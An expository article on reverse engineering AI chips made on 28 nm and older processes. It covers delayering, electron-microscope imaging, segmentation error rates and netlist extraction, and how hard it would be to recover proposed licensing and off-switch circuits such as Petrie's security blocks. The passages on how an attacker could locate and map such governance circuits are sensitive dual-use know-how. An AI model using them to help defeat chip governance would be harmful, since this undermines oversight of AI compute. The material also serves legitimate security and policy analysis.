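# Reverse engineering AI chips made on mature process nodes

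## Mature-node AI chips and the circuits that license or attest them

Reverse engineering a chip means recovering its design from the chip itself. An analyst opens the package, removes the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and reconstructs the circuit diagram from the images. Companies do this to study competitors and look for patent infringement, governments to check for tampering, and attackers to look for weaknesses.

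AI policy researchers have recently proposed adding circuits to AI chips that let a chip run only under a valid licence, or let it prove its identity or location to an outsider. These governance circuits have to work even though the chip's owner may want to remove them and can take the chip apart to reverse engineer them. The difficulty of reverse engineering depends a good deal on the manufacturing process. Public research covers older processes, at 28 nanometres (nm) and above, best.

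### From transistors to a netlist

A digital chip is a very large number of transistors wired together as switches. The voltage on one terminal of a transistor, called the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others. Engineers also use "gate" to mean a logic gate, which is a handful of transistors that computes a simple function. For instance, a NAND gate uses four transistors and outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Other small groups of transistors form flip-flops, which hold one bit from one tick of the chip's clock to the next.

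Engineers now describe ordinary logic in code instead of drawing it by hand. Software translates the code into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. The software then picks a standard cell, a ready-made layout from a library, for each gate and places the cells in rows. The same NAND cell may appear a hundred thousand times on one chip with the same shape, so an analyst who has identified it once can search for all the other copies.

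The wires run above the transistors in a stack of metal layers. Insulation separates the layers, and small vertical plugs called vias connect each layer to the next. All of this sits on a die, the piece of silicon inside the package.

A reverse engineer works backwards from the die to the netlist. The recovered netlist lacks the original design's names, comments and division into modules. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) use the field's term for this, a "sea of gates", in *SoK*, a review of 187 publications on hardware reverse engineering.

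Manufacturers call each generation of their technology a process node and label it with a length, such as 28 nm, that no longer matches any one feature on the chip. At 28 nm and above, transistors are planar, meaning current flows through a flat strip at the silicon surface with the gate on top. Newer FinFET transistors raise that strip into a thin fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. Karadağ and colleagues date the arrival of FinFETs to about 2012. They found only four publications on FinFET chips and none on the gate-all-around transistors that followed about ten years later.

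US law uses the same cutoff. The federal definition, in eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, counts a logic chip as legacy if it has planar transistors and belongs to the 28 nm generation or an older one. It excludes chips with FinFET or gate-all-around transistors, chips critical to national security, and chips that use advanced three-dimensional packaging, such as dies attached directly to one another. A 55 nm die with memory stacked on it would therefore probably fall outside the legal category, even though its logic is planar. "Mature node" here means 28 nm or older with planar transistors, however the die is packaged.

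### Which AI chips use mature nodes

Ten years ago, some of the leading AI hardware was made on mature nodes. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running trained neural networks, was a 28 nm design. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports a peak of 92 trillion operations per second (TOPS) and use in Google's data centres since 2015. Nvidia's K80, a graphics card popular with neural network researchers at the time, had two 28 nm dies of 561 square millimetres each.

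Jouppi and colleagues also published the TPU's floor plan. Data buffers take 37% of the die, arithmetic 30%, input and output 10%, and control 2%. An analyst looking for a small control circuit on a chip like this can set most of the area aside early because it repeats the same few structures.

Few mature-node AI chips, if any, compete with the leading ones today. Recent examples are mostly research chips and low-power devices. Many of them use in-memory computing, which stores a neural network's weights in memory cells and does the multiplication there or right beside them, saving the energy of moving the weights. In the analog version, each cell's electrical conductance represents a weight, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The American company Mythic sells chips of this kind. Its M1108 and M1076 use a 40 nm process, according to EnterpriseAI's *Mythic AI Targets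 the Edge AI Market* (2021), and the M1076 draws three to four watts.

*A 14.08-to-135.69Token/s ReRAM-on-Logic Stacked...* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 55 nm research chip for language models with four dies of resistive memory stacked on top. It peaks at 2.33 TOPS, about a fortieth of Google's 2015 chip. Four of these chips together run LLaMA2-7B, a small language model from 2023, at 17.82 tokens (word fragments) per second, which is fast enough for one person to read along but far below what a data centre needs. Dong and colleagues compare their chip with several designs, including two 28 nm in-memory chips from 2025, LLM-CIM and CELLA.

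Newer commercial designs are also moving off mature nodes, wholly or in part. Mythic's next processor, Vanguard, is due in 2027. Mythic's *Analog Era, Scaled Up* describes its two dies, a 28 nm analog die with 30 million computing cells and a 5 nm digital die that handles control. Mythic's memory supplier advertises an efficiency of 120 TOPS per watt for the new generation in Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026). Mythic's chief executive told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that the analog part can only multiply matrices, which is 95% of the problem, and that digital logic has to do the rest. A licence checker is digital control logic, so on a chip like Vanguard it would naturally go on the 5 nm die, and an analyst would learn little about it from the 28 nm die.

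*TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that TetraMem, another analog company, has moved from 22 nm to 12 nm. *Skymizer partners with Egis to develop 12nm and 6nm AI accelerators* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese startup Skymizer also chose 12 nm, for a chip meant to run language models of three trillion parameters on three cards. Both chips use an older process than leading accelerators do, but 12 nm is still much more advanced than the mature-node cutoff.

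The more plausible places for a mature-node governance circuit, if anyone builds one, are a low-power device, a chip from a country that cannot buy newer manufacturing equipment, or a small security chip mounted beside a faster processor. It would probably not be on a leading accelerator.

### Licences and attestations

A licence here is a signed message that permits a chip to run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip runs only if it holds a licence, as a tool for enforcing safety rules or international agreements. If a smuggler diverts the chip, the authority stops issuing licences for it and the chip stops being useful.

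Attestation leaves the chip running and gives an outsider information about it. In the usual scheme, the outsider sends a fresh random number, the chip signs that number together with a statement about itself, and the outsider checks the signature. The fresh number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The statement might identify the chip or the software on it. The outsider can also time the exchange to limit where the chip could be. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the request came from at most 300 kilometres away. O'Gara and colleagues see this as a way for owners to show that their chips have not gone to a restricted buyer.

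A chip needs its own private key to attest, because it signs the attestation itself. To check a licence, it needs only the authority's public key, which does not have to be secret. The authority keeps the private key that signs licences.

Some of these functions already exist in commercial products. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 governance mechanisms, notes that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip, has keys fused into it at the factory and can produce attestation reports. Intel has sold processor features that customers unlock with a licence through Intel On Demand. But a governance circuit would face stronger attacks than these products do. Commercial versions typically offer little defence against a well-resourced attacker with physical possession of the hardware, a weakness that CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) treats as the main technical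 problem.

Off-switches built into the silicon are further from deployment. In April 2026, Ansari classed them as "requires R&D", a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. No prototype has become public since. As far as anyone outside the chip companies knows, no AI chip in use has such a circuit.

### Petrie's security block

The most detailed design on paper comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Petrie had earlier proposed a licensing scheme in firmware, the low-level software on a chip, as a quicker stopgap. The newer design is pure circuitry: thousands of small, independent "security blocks" spread across an AI chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip cannot do without. A block works like this:

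1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the logic it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a number for one-time use. It consists of 128 random bits from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose output flips back and forth with slightly unpredictable timing.
3. Other logic on the chip carries the nonce out, and the owner passes it to the authorizer, which might be a regulator or a group of states.
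4. If the authorizer approves, it signs the nonce with its private key and returns the result. This is the licence.
5. The block checks the signature against the authorizer's public key, which is hardwired: the key is part of the chip's layout, and nobody can rewrite it later.
6. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. Every operation it permits subtracts one. At zero, the logic stops again.

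Petrie calls this a deadman's switch. The authorizer turns a chip off by no longer sending it licences, so it never has to send an "off" command, which would be useless against a shielded chip with no internet connection.

The nonce ties each licence to one request by one block. An attacker could record old licences and wait for a nonce to come up again, but the odds are hopeless. Suppose a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renew twice a day for five years. That makes about 36 trillion licences, and the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any of the old ones is 36 trillion divided by 2<sup>128</sup>, or roughly 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. (Petrie's footnote gives the same total but assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, which would make it ten times smaller. It makes no practical difference.)

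For the signature check, Petrie picks ECDSA, a widely used scheme based on elliptic curves. A signature is a pair of numbers, *r* and *s*. The block has a fixed point *G* on the curve, the public key *Q*, which is another point on it, and a number *e* computed from the nonce. It calculates the point

*R* = (*e*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*

with the divisions done in modular arithmetic, and accepts the licence if the first coordinate of *R* matches *r*. The private key is the number *d* for which *Q* = *dG*. Producing a pair that passes is easy for someone who knows *d* and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible on today's computers for someone who does not. The chip never contains *d*, so there is no signing key in it to steal.

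The block can control very simple logic. Petrie's minimal example is a switch that sends a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. The designer would put the transistors for this essential logic next to those for the security logic, so that tampering with one risks breaking the other. Since every block acts independently, an attacker has to get past most of them without damaging the chip.

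The circuitry for ECDSA arithmetic accounts for nearly all of a block's size. Petrie starts from a published compact circuit of just under 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. These are paper estimates, since nobody has laid out the block.

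They also assume a leading chip. A 28 nm die as large as one of the K80's holds around 7 billion transistors, and the same 10,000 blocks would use almost 6% of them. A designer on a mature node would probably use fewer blocks, and a thousand would take about 0.6%. A 28 nm chip also loses one of Petrie's defences against physical editing of the circuit, which relies on the newest chips' features being too small for most common editing tools.

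Petrie also sketches alternative blocks, in case one type turns out to have a flaw. One replaces the random number generator with a counter stored in antifuses, tiny elements that a high voltage can set permanently. Others avoid public-key cryptography by keeping secret keys or long strings of secret bits in antifuses, so they do contain secrets that an attacker could steal.

### Locating, mapping and understanding

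"Reverse engineering the security block" could mean any of three jobs, and a time estimate is of little use unless it is clear which job it covers. Karadağ and colleagues describe a similar range of goals for netlist analysis, from finding regions of interest to understanding whole algorithms.

Locating the circuit means finding where it sits on the die and roughly which gates belong to it, which doesn't require a perfect netlist. With Petrie's design, an analyst might notice a cluster of about 9,000 gates that recurs thousands of times, even after misreading some of the gates in each copy.

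Mapping means recovering the block's netlist, meaning every gate, every connection, and every wire that crosses into the surrounding logic. One misread connection between the allowance counter and the packet switch could keep an inspector from seeing how the block stops the chip. An inspector who has the original design and wants to know whether the factory built it faithfully may need only an accurate map. Petrie proposes that inspectors do this kind of work, taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes.

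Understanding a mapped circuit means being able to explain what it does, for example that one group of gates verifies an ECDSA signature, that certain flip-flops hold the allowance, and that the count starts at zero and goes up only after a valid licence. It also means spotting where the circuit departs from what its designer intended, which is what an attacker would most like to know. Software helps least at this stage. Karadağ and colleagues found that most published methods deal with the early steps, such as grouping gates and recognizing modules. For the last step, working out what a recovered algorithm is for, the only method in the literature is manual analysis by experts.

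## From packaged chip to circuit diagram

Getting from a packaged chip to a netlist takes five stages, which Karadağ and colleagues call sample preparation, imaging, stitching and stacking, segmentation, and netlist extraction. The first two take place in a laboratory and destroy the chip. The other three are done mostly by software.

| Stage | Starts with | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Sample preparation | A packaged chip | A bare die with one layer exposed |
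| Imaging | The exposed layer | Up to about a thousand overlapping images |
| Stitching and stacking | The images of all layers | One large picture per layer, aligned with its neighbours |
| Segmentation | The aligned pictures | Outlines of wires, vias and transistors |
| Netlist extraction | The outlines | A list of gates and their connections |

Sample preparation and imaging alternate. If a layer comes out badly, nobody can go back to it on that chip.

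### Sample preparation

Laboratories first remove the package. Most packages are plastic, and laboratories usually dissolve them with acid. Some packages have a cover that can be removed mechanically. If one metal lid covers several dies, the laboratory mills it away.

Next, the analyst often sacrifices one chip to make a cross-section, a cut straight down through every layer. The cut edge shows how many layers there are, how thick each one is and what it is made of, which the analyst needs to know to plan how to remove them. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for attacks that involve reverse engineering, explains that a laboratory with a database of manufacturing processes can also use these measurements to identify the process that made the chip.

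Then the delayering begins. There are four main families of methods:

- Wet etching dissolves material in a liquid. It is cheap, and a well-chosen liquid attacks one material and leaves the next one alone. But most liquids eat sideways as well as down, so they can undercut the fine wires that the analyst wants to see.
- Mechanical polishing grinds the die against an abrasive surface, often with some chemical help. It can take an even layer off a large area. It also depends heavily on the operator's skill, and it leaves particles behind.
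- Plasma etching uses a reactive gas. It cuts mostly straight down and can stop to within tens of nanometres, but the equipment costs far more than a wet bench.
- Ion-beam milling knocks atoms off the surface with fast, heavy ions. It works on metal and insulation alike and gives fine control over depth, which suits the thinnest layers. A focused beam covers only a small area at a time.

Laboratories usually combine several methods on one chip because the upper metal layers are thick and coarse, the lower ones are thin and fine, and the metal and insulation can change from layer to layer.

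All of them have to keep the surface flat, because a slanted surface cuts through several layers at once. On one 45 nm chip, the polysilicon layer, which forms the gates of the transistors, is 65 nm thick. If the surface is tilted by 0.007 degrees, it will go from the top of that layer to the bottom across a region half a millimetre wide. Across one of the K80's dies, which would be about 24 millimetres on a side if square, a tilt of 0.00016 degrees is enough to cut through a layer of the same thickness. Polishing also wears down edges and corners faster than the middle. This is probably part of why published studies often cover a small region instead of a whole die.

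The analyst also has to stop once the insulation over the wires is gone, before damaging the wires or the layer below. Laboratories look at the surface under a microscope between steps, and some estimate how much material remains. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019), an overview of the field, treats equipment for measuring the remaining thickness as essential for modern chips. Even so, the decision to stop often depends on judgement, which varies between operators.

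### Imaging

A light microscope can resolve features down to about 200 nm, which is enough for the top metal layers and for checking progress, but not for the lower layers of a mature-node chip. X-ray microscopes can look through a chip without taking it apart, but they are slow, and the sharpest ones need a particle accelerator's beam. So analysts use a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps an electron beam across the surface and records what comes back from each point.

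Two kinds of electrons come back from the sample, and each has its own detector. Backscattered electrons are beam electrons that bounce off atoms in the sample. Heavy atoms send back more of them than light atoms do, so copper wires look bright against the insulation, and analysts prefer the backscatter detector for metal layers. Secondary electrons are slower electrons that the beam knocks out of the surface. The number that escape depends on the shape of the surface, so edges and steps stand out. Analysts use them for transistor gates, where fine relief matters more than the difference between materials.

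Most of the other choices trade image quality against scan time. Smaller pixels separate wires that would otherwise blur together, and a longer stay on each pixel reduces noise, but both slow the scan. Settings that work well on one microscope may work poorly on another, even for the same layer of the same chip.

### Stitching and stacking

An SEM can image only a small part of a layer at once, so it photographs the layer as a grid of overlapping tiles. Hepp and colleagues put the number of tiles at up to 1,000. To join two neighbouring tiles, software slides one over the other to find the position where the overlapping strips match best.

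Matching neighbours one pair at a time lets small errors add up. A thousand tiles make a grid of about 32 by 32, so if every join is off by one pixel in the same direction, the error across the layer is about 30 pixels. Better programs avoid this by adjusting many tiles together. Areas full of identical structures, such as the data buffers on Google's first TPU, make alignment harder because the strips may match almost equally well in several positions.

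Stacking aligns each finished picture with the layers above and below it. The analyst or the software picks anchor points, which are places that should coincide on both layers, and warps one picture until they do. Small misalignments are harmless because designers make the metal a little wider where a via lands. If the shift is large enough that the via misses its wire in the picture, the netlist will lack a connection that the chip has.

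### Segmentation: finding the gates

Segmentation labels every pixel in an image as wire, via, part of a transistor or background. People used to do this by hand, first crawling over large printed images and later drawing on a screen. Modern chips have too many transistors for this to be practical.

One way to identify gates is template matching, which compares each part of the image with a library of reference pictures, one for each standard cell. If the analyst has no library for the manufacturing process, one must first be built from the images, by hand or with software that looks for recurring patterns. Hepp and colleagues describe a version in which software groups similar-looking cells and the function of each group is worked out once.

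In transistor-level recognition, software finds the transistors and the wiring between them, then works out the gates from those. *IC Reverse Engineering Netlist Extraction* (Asadi, 2021) describes a method that computes a descriptor from how a gate's transistors connect and looks it up in a database. The chip maker Tekmos describes a similar process with two passes in *reverse engineering netlist extraction*. The first pass groups the transistors that connect a wire to the power supply or ground and treats each group as a simple gate. The second looks for sets of simple gates that form a larger circuit, such as a flip-flop.

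Template matching is the natural choice for ordinary logic with clean images, because analysts have to work out each type of cell only once. But a wrong entry in the library repeats the same mistake everywhere that cell appears. Transistor-level recognition can handle hand-drawn cells and cells that nobody has seen before, but it needs good images of the lowest layers at every gate, and those layers are the hardest to expose.

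### Segmentation: finding the wires

The simplest way to find the wires in an image of a metal layer is to count everything above a certain brightness as metal. This fails when the brightness varies across the image or two wires blur into one. More careful methods use what the analyst knows about the process, such as how wide the wires are and how far apart they have to be.

Most recent work uses neural networks trained on images that people have labelled. These networks can handle messier images, but they tend to work well only on chips like the ones they were trained on, because wire shapes and materials vary between manufacturing processes, and image contrast and noise vary between laboratories. The usual remedy is to label some images from each new chip, sometimes from each layer, and retrain the network.

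In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) measured how bad the problem is and partly solved it. They collected images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with structures from about 200 nm down to 20 nm. They trained several networks on seven of the chips, then tested them on new images of those chips and on images of the other seven. U-Net, a standard network for this task, made 4.44 wiring errors per 100 metal lines on the chips it was trained on and about 45 on the others.

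Their own system, SAMSEM, adapts SAM2, a general image model from Meta. Without further training, SAM2 made 75.6 errors per 100 lines, too many to be useful. After training, neighbouring wires still fused because SAM2 shrinks each image to 1,024 pixels on a side, and an SEM image can be ten times as large. Cutting the image into small patches fixed that, but when a patch contained only metal or only background, the model had nothing to compare and marked wires that did not exist. SAMSEM therefore runs both versions and picks the better result for each patch. If both look too noisy, it flags the patch for a person.

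This brought the error rate down to 0.72% on familiar chips and 5.53% on unfamiliar ones. The best earlier method had an error rate of 22.25% on the unfamiliar chips, even though it had trained on unlabelled images of them. SAMSEM's error rate kept falling as Gehrmann and colleagues added chips to the training set, and it had not levelled off at seven. They have published a final version that was trained on all 14 chips and can run on consumer hardware. An analyst with a new mature-node chip can start from this version instead of from scratch, but at a 5.53% error rate they would still have many errors to correct by hand.

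### Counting connections instead of pixels

Many papers score segmentation by the share of pixels labeled correctly, which is a poor measure for judging whether the extracted circuit is correct. In an image 10,000 pixels on a side, a false bridge between two wires, five pixels wide and ten long, makes only 50 of 100 million pixels wrong, but it joins two signals that should be separate. If the software draws every wire one pixel too thick, it gets far more pixels wrong and may not change the circuit at all.

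Gehrmann and colleagues count "electrically significant differences" instead. There are four kinds: a short (two separate wires joined), an open (one wire broken in two), a wire that does not exist, and a wire that the software missed. The error rate is the number of these per metal line. Their results show how far the two measures can come apart:

| Method | Correct pixels, familiar chips | Wiring errors, familiar chips | Wiring errors, unfamiliar chips |
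|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSEM | 97.2% | 0.72% | 5.53% |
| SAMSEM, small patches only | 95.4% | 0.78% | 9.52% |
| U-Net | 96.6% | 4.44% | 44.90% |

On familiar chips, U-Net gets more pixels right than the patch version of SAMSEM but makes more than five times as many wiring errors, so pixel accuracy is the wrong basis for choosing between them.

Gehrmann and colleagues also tried training the model with a penalty for connection errors (false shorts and opens) as well as wrong pixels. This cut the error rate from 0.88% to 0.72% on familiar chips but raised it slightly on unfamiliar ones, from 5.21% to 5.53%, with fewer shorts but more opens. The benefit may therefore not carry over to a new chip.

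Mistakes in the hand-made labels can also lower a score. One image accounted for 92 of SAMSEM's 263 errors on familiar chips because its labels were slightly misaligned with the picture. Without that image's errors, the error rate would be a little under 0.5%. In a few other places, the labellers could not tell whether two wires touched.

### One gate from image to netlist

A two-input NAND gate is enough to show how shapes become a netlist entry. The analyst reads it from the bottom up.

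1. The lowest picture shows two horizontal strips of active silicon. Transistors in the upper strip conduct when their input is 0, and those in the lower strip conduct when it is 1.
2. The polysilicon picture shows two vertical lines that cross both strips. Each crossing is a transistor, which makes four. Each line is one of the gate's inputs, because it controls one transistor in each strip.
3. The first metal layer connects both ends of the upper strip to the power supply and its middle to the output. Either of the upper transistors can therefore pull the output up to 1 alone.
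4. The same metal layer connects one end of the lower strip to ground and the other end to the output. Current has to pass through both lower transistors, so the output drops to 0 only when both inputs are 1. This is a NAND gate.
5. From the first input, a via leads up to a long wire on the second metal layer. The wire ends at another via, which leads down to the output of a flip-flop. All of this metal is one electrical connection, and the software gives it an arbitrary name, say n17. It follows the second input and the output in the same way and names them n42 and n88.

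The netlist entry then reads:

`NAND2 U305 (.A(n17), .B(n42), .Y(n88));`

A two-input NAND gate, which the software has labelled U305, takes its inputs from n17 and n42 and drives n88. The designer's own name for n17, perhaps "licence_valid", does not appear. With template matching, the software recognizes the whole cell at once and skips the first four steps.

Suppose a speck of dust hides part of the wire for n42. The gate's second input then appears unconnected. Every input in working logic needs a signal, so software can easily find this error, and a person can go back to the image and correct the connection. A false short between n17 and n42 is also easy to find, because two outputs appear to drive the same wire.

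Two errors together can be harder to notice than one. If the wire for n42 looks broken and the loose end looks fused to its neighbour n43, the netlist entry lists n17 and n43 as the gate's inputs. As long as n42 also goes somewhere else, every input has a signal and every wire has one source, so the netlist describes a valid circuit even though it differs from the one on the chip.

### How errors start and spread

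Most problems start in the laboratory. Dust hides wires. Residue from delayering changes the brightness of the image and can trap electric charge from the microscope's beam, distorting the image further. Uneven delayering leaves some wires buried and wears others away. Karadağ and colleagues point out that most segmentation software assumes clean input, which no laboratory can produce, so these flaws tend to cause false shorts and opens.

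SAMSEM's worst results on unfamiliar chips fit this pattern. In one image, the vias had dark halos that looked like gaps in the wires, and some vias had come out during preparation. In others, delayering had removed the wires and left only their outlines. The errors were also concentrated in a few images, with 12 of the 66 test images containing at least 390 of the 838 errors. An analyst might remove nearly half the errors by preparing those areas again from another copy of the chip.

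At Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, Harris, Larson and colleagues studied how to measure errors in a layout recovered under a microscope when the original design is available. *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts* describes how wires in the recovered layout can swell until they touch, shrink until they split, lose small bites from their edges, or shift where two tiles meet. Many of these flaws are harmless, so comparing shapes produces too many false alarms. One method they tested, which models the electrical resistance of every piece of metal, reported over 22,000 differences because of a single hole in a wire that still conducted.

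Harris and colleagues' better method was to cut out a small patch of the chip, follow each wire in from the edge, and note where it comes out again. An extra exit in the recovered layout means there is a short inside the patch, and a missing exit means there is an open. They compared this method with a standard industry tool they had adapted. Both found all the simple errors. On five harder cases, the standard tool missed two: a short combined with an open, and an open combined with a missing wire. The exit-counting method caught both but had trouble when one wire at the edge of the patch appeared as two. They recommend using the two methods together.

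An attacker usually has no original to compare with, but can take apart more chips of the same design. Dust rarely lands in the same place twice, so a connection that is unclear on one chip may be clear on the next. Extra chips also replace layers that an operator has ruined. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several samples, because the steps depend on one another and some mistakes are irreversible. Needing several samples is a minor obstacle when the chip is on open sale, but a bigger one for an inspector who has only one suspicious chip.

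People are still involved at almost every stage. They judge when to stop delayering, adjust the microscope, label training images, identify unfamiliar cells and resolve connections that software has flagged. Karadağ and colleagues think full automation is unlikely in the near future.

### A 45 nm module, layer by layer

*A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node* (Patel, Baur and colleagues, 2021), from the research institute Battelle and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, is one of the more detailed accounts of the physical work. The team took apart a serial interface, a small circuit that passes data between chips. It measured about 500 by 100 micrometres, and its smallest features were 40 nm across. The team had to expose and image 24 layers, made up of 11 metal layers, the vias between them and the transistor layers underneath.

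They polished down through the thick upper layers, switching materials as the wires got finer. The lowest layers were too thin for that, so they turned the die over and worked from the back, etching away most of the silicon and finishing with an ion beam. Working from both sides takes more than one sample. This chip also had a layer of oxide buried under its transistors, which most chips lack. The oxide helped because an etch that removes silicon quickly can slow down sharply when it reaches oxide.

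Between steps, they checked each surface in a desktop SEM and sent it for full imaging only once the features were clear enough to tell apart. Software then traced the shapes on every layer and combined them into a layout of the whole module.

The region that Patel and colleagues recovered was about 0.05 square millimetres, and one of the K80's dies is roughly 11,000 times as large. But a governance circuit can also be tiny. At the average density of a 28 nm die like the K80's, one of Petrie's security blocks would take up about 0.003 square millimetres, so around 15 would fit into the recovered region. An analyst would first have to find a block, though, and its wires would be finer than the ones Patel and colleagues dealt with.

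An earlier project involving some of the same researchers recovered a netlist from a chip made on an older process. In *A Decomposition Workflow for Integrated Circuit Verification and Validation*, Kimura, Scholl and colleagues (2020) delayered a commercial 130 nm microcontroller and recovered the layout and netlist of two parts of it, a memory array and a communications interface. They also planted various errors in the layout of an arithmetic unit, extracted a netlist from each altered version, and compared it with the original using formal verification, a mathematical proof of whether two circuits behave the same. The comparison exposed the planted errors. This is good evidence for the later stages of the workflow but weaker evidence for the laboratory stages, because the planted errors were in design files.

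Error rates for the whole process are much harder to find than error rates for one step. As late as 2019, *Integrated flow for reverse engineering of nanoscale technologies* presented its comparison of a recovered layout with the known design as the first quantitative one. According to *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions*, by Lippmann, Bette and colleagues, the RESEC project has since set out to build and test a complete process for chips at 40 nm and below, using a test design with deliberately added malicious circuits.

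### Errors in a block of 9,000 gates

Gehrmann and colleagues' figures can be used to roughly estimate the number of errors in a governance circuit. Petrie's block has about 9,000 gates, each with an output that connects to other gates. If each connection consists of five metal lines on various layers, which is a guess, the block has 45,000 lines. Segmentation would then leave about 320 wiring errors at an error rate of 0.72%, and about 2,500 at 5.53%. Mistakes in reading vias and identifying cells would add to these.

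A few hundred errors are far too many for mapping the block, though they would hardly matter for locating it. Someone would have to go through them, but software could list most of them, because most break a rule such as each wire having only one source.

Petrie's design also helps the analyst because it puts thousands of these blocks on the same die. Even if the layout software arranged each block differently, their netlists should largely agree, so a connection that appears in 19 out of 20 copies is probably real. Comparing copies would remove most of the random errors caused by dust and noise, without requiring a second chip. It would not catch a mistake repeated in every copy, such as one caused by a wrong entry in the cell library.

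## What is routine at 28 nm, and for whom

Companies sell reverse engineering as an ordinary service. Some of these services are routine for chips at 28 nm and above, as is commonly claimed, but it is doubtful that others are. Whether the work is routine also depends on who does it, because few laboratories own the equipment.

### Four services under one name

In a teardown, analysts open a product, photograph the dies inside, and identify who made them and what their large regions do, without tracing the wiring.

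A process analysis determines how the factory made the chip. Analysts measure the layers in cross-section, identify the materials and work out the sequence of manufacturing steps. This takes only a few cuts through the chip and reveals almost nothing about what the circuit computes.

Circuit extraction is the full workflow from chip to netlist, and jobs vary enormously in size. A patent lawyer, for example, may need only one block extracted to show that part of a competitor's chip works the way a patent describes. The analyst can then concentrate on that region and check doubtful connections by hand. Another customer may want the whole digital chip, which can have billions of transistors, far too many to check by hand.

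| Service | What the customer gets | Routine at 28 nm? |
|---|---|---|
| Teardown | Photographs, a parts list, a rough floor plan | Yes |
| Process analysis | Materials, layer thicknesses, manufacturing steps | Yes |
| Extraction of a chosen block | The block's circuit diagram or netlist | Yes for a specialist laboratory, with correction by hand |
| Extraction of a whole digital chip | A netlist of everything on the die | Plausible for small chips, unproven in public for large ones |

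An attacker who wants to study a governance circuit mainly needs block extraction. If a designer spreads a thousand of Petrie's security blocks evenly over a die as large as one of the K80's, there will be nearly two per square millimetre, and an analyst who extracts five square millimetres can expect to find about nine copies. Five square millimetres is a hundred times the area that Patel and colleagues recovered at 45 nm, but less than 1% of the die. Whole-chip extraction matters more to an inspector who has to rule out a malicious change anywhere on the chip.

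### What the firms say they can do

The Canadian company TechInsights lists teardowns, process analysis, circuit extraction and analysis of whole systems as separate services in *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering*, a page for prospective customers. It says most semiconductor devices can be reverse engineered, including logic chips, memory and stacked packages. A teardown may take weeks, and full circuit extraction several months. Its customers include chip designers, foundries, car suppliers, patent lawyers and investors.

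TechInsights doesn't say whether circuit extraction stops working at some node, what its error rate is, or how much of a chip "full" extraction covers. Its *Critical process technology insights for patent owners & product development teams* advertises reports on new devices "across all current process types and nodes", but that claim is about process analysis, which is a separate service. It isn't evidence that TechInsights can recover netlists at every node.

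Dick James, a fellow emeritus at TechInsights, is a better source on circuit extraction. He described the company's workflow for chips at 5 nm and beyond in the trade magazine *Semiconductor Digest*. His rule of thumb is that each feature should be at least five to ten pixels wide in the image. In Samsung's Exynos 990 phone processor, some gaps between wires are only 6 nm wide, so the pixels have to be 1 nm or smaller. At that resolution, each layer takes tens of thousands of images, which software has to align to within a pixel or two at every seam.

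The same rule makes 28 nm look much easier. The finest wires at that node are around 45 nm wide, so 5 nm pixels would do, and the same area needs only a twenty-fifth as many. But one layer of a large die like the K80's would still take about 22 trillion pixels, or 84,000 images of the size James describes, before any overlap. The thousand tiles that Hepp and colleagues give as an upper figure would cover about seven square millimetres at these settings, which is plenty for a block or even a small chip, but only about 1% of a K80 die.

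Stitching on this scale takes a lot of computing power, but anyone can rent it. In James's example, a mosaic of 567 images took 33 hours to align on an ordinary processor, about three hours on a graphics chip and 17 minutes on a cloud service.

Segmentation seems less settled. James says that a person can tune the brightness threshold for a couple of images but not for thousands, and that choosing it automatically usually gave inaccurate results. A neural network did better on wires. For vias, the first network beat thresholding but wasn't good enough, and a second did about as well. The team was testing several others. James, too, gives no error rate for the finished circuit.

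TechInsights and James both have an interest in sounding capable. But the smaller extractions are probably fairly accurate, because the other side in a patent case has a strong incentive to look for mistakes in an extracted circuit diagram. Claims about whole chips don't get comparable scrutiny.

Patent lawyers were the original market for this kind of netlist extraction, according to Tekmos' *new ways to reverse engineering a chip*. Tekmos has used the technology in its own work and says it has made extracting a design from an existing chip much easier. It adds that its customers need more than a list of transistors. Such a list can describe the circuit correctly, but practical work requires a description in terms of gates, flip-flops, memories and analog blocks. Two firms that both promise "extraction" could therefore deliver quite different things.

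Tekmos also often tests a design by building an emulator from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic can be reconfigured, and running it in the customer's own system to catch rare combinations of inputs that simulation would miss. The company acknowledges that this tests only what the customer's software happens to do. That could be a serious gap for a licence circuit, because a system that always supplies valid licences will never exercise the logic that rejects a bad one.

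### What the published research supports

Academic papers give less reason for confidence. Of the 187 publications that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed in March 2026, 87 are mainly about recovering circuits from chips. The others deal with FPGAs or with analysing netlists already recovered. The review compares 40 of the 87 by process node, and most of those cover nodes between 180 and 28 nm, which factories introduced between 1999 and 2010. The four FinFET papers are the only ones at 22 nm or below. Another 39 papers don't disclose the node, so it is hard to know what their results mean for a 28 nm chip.

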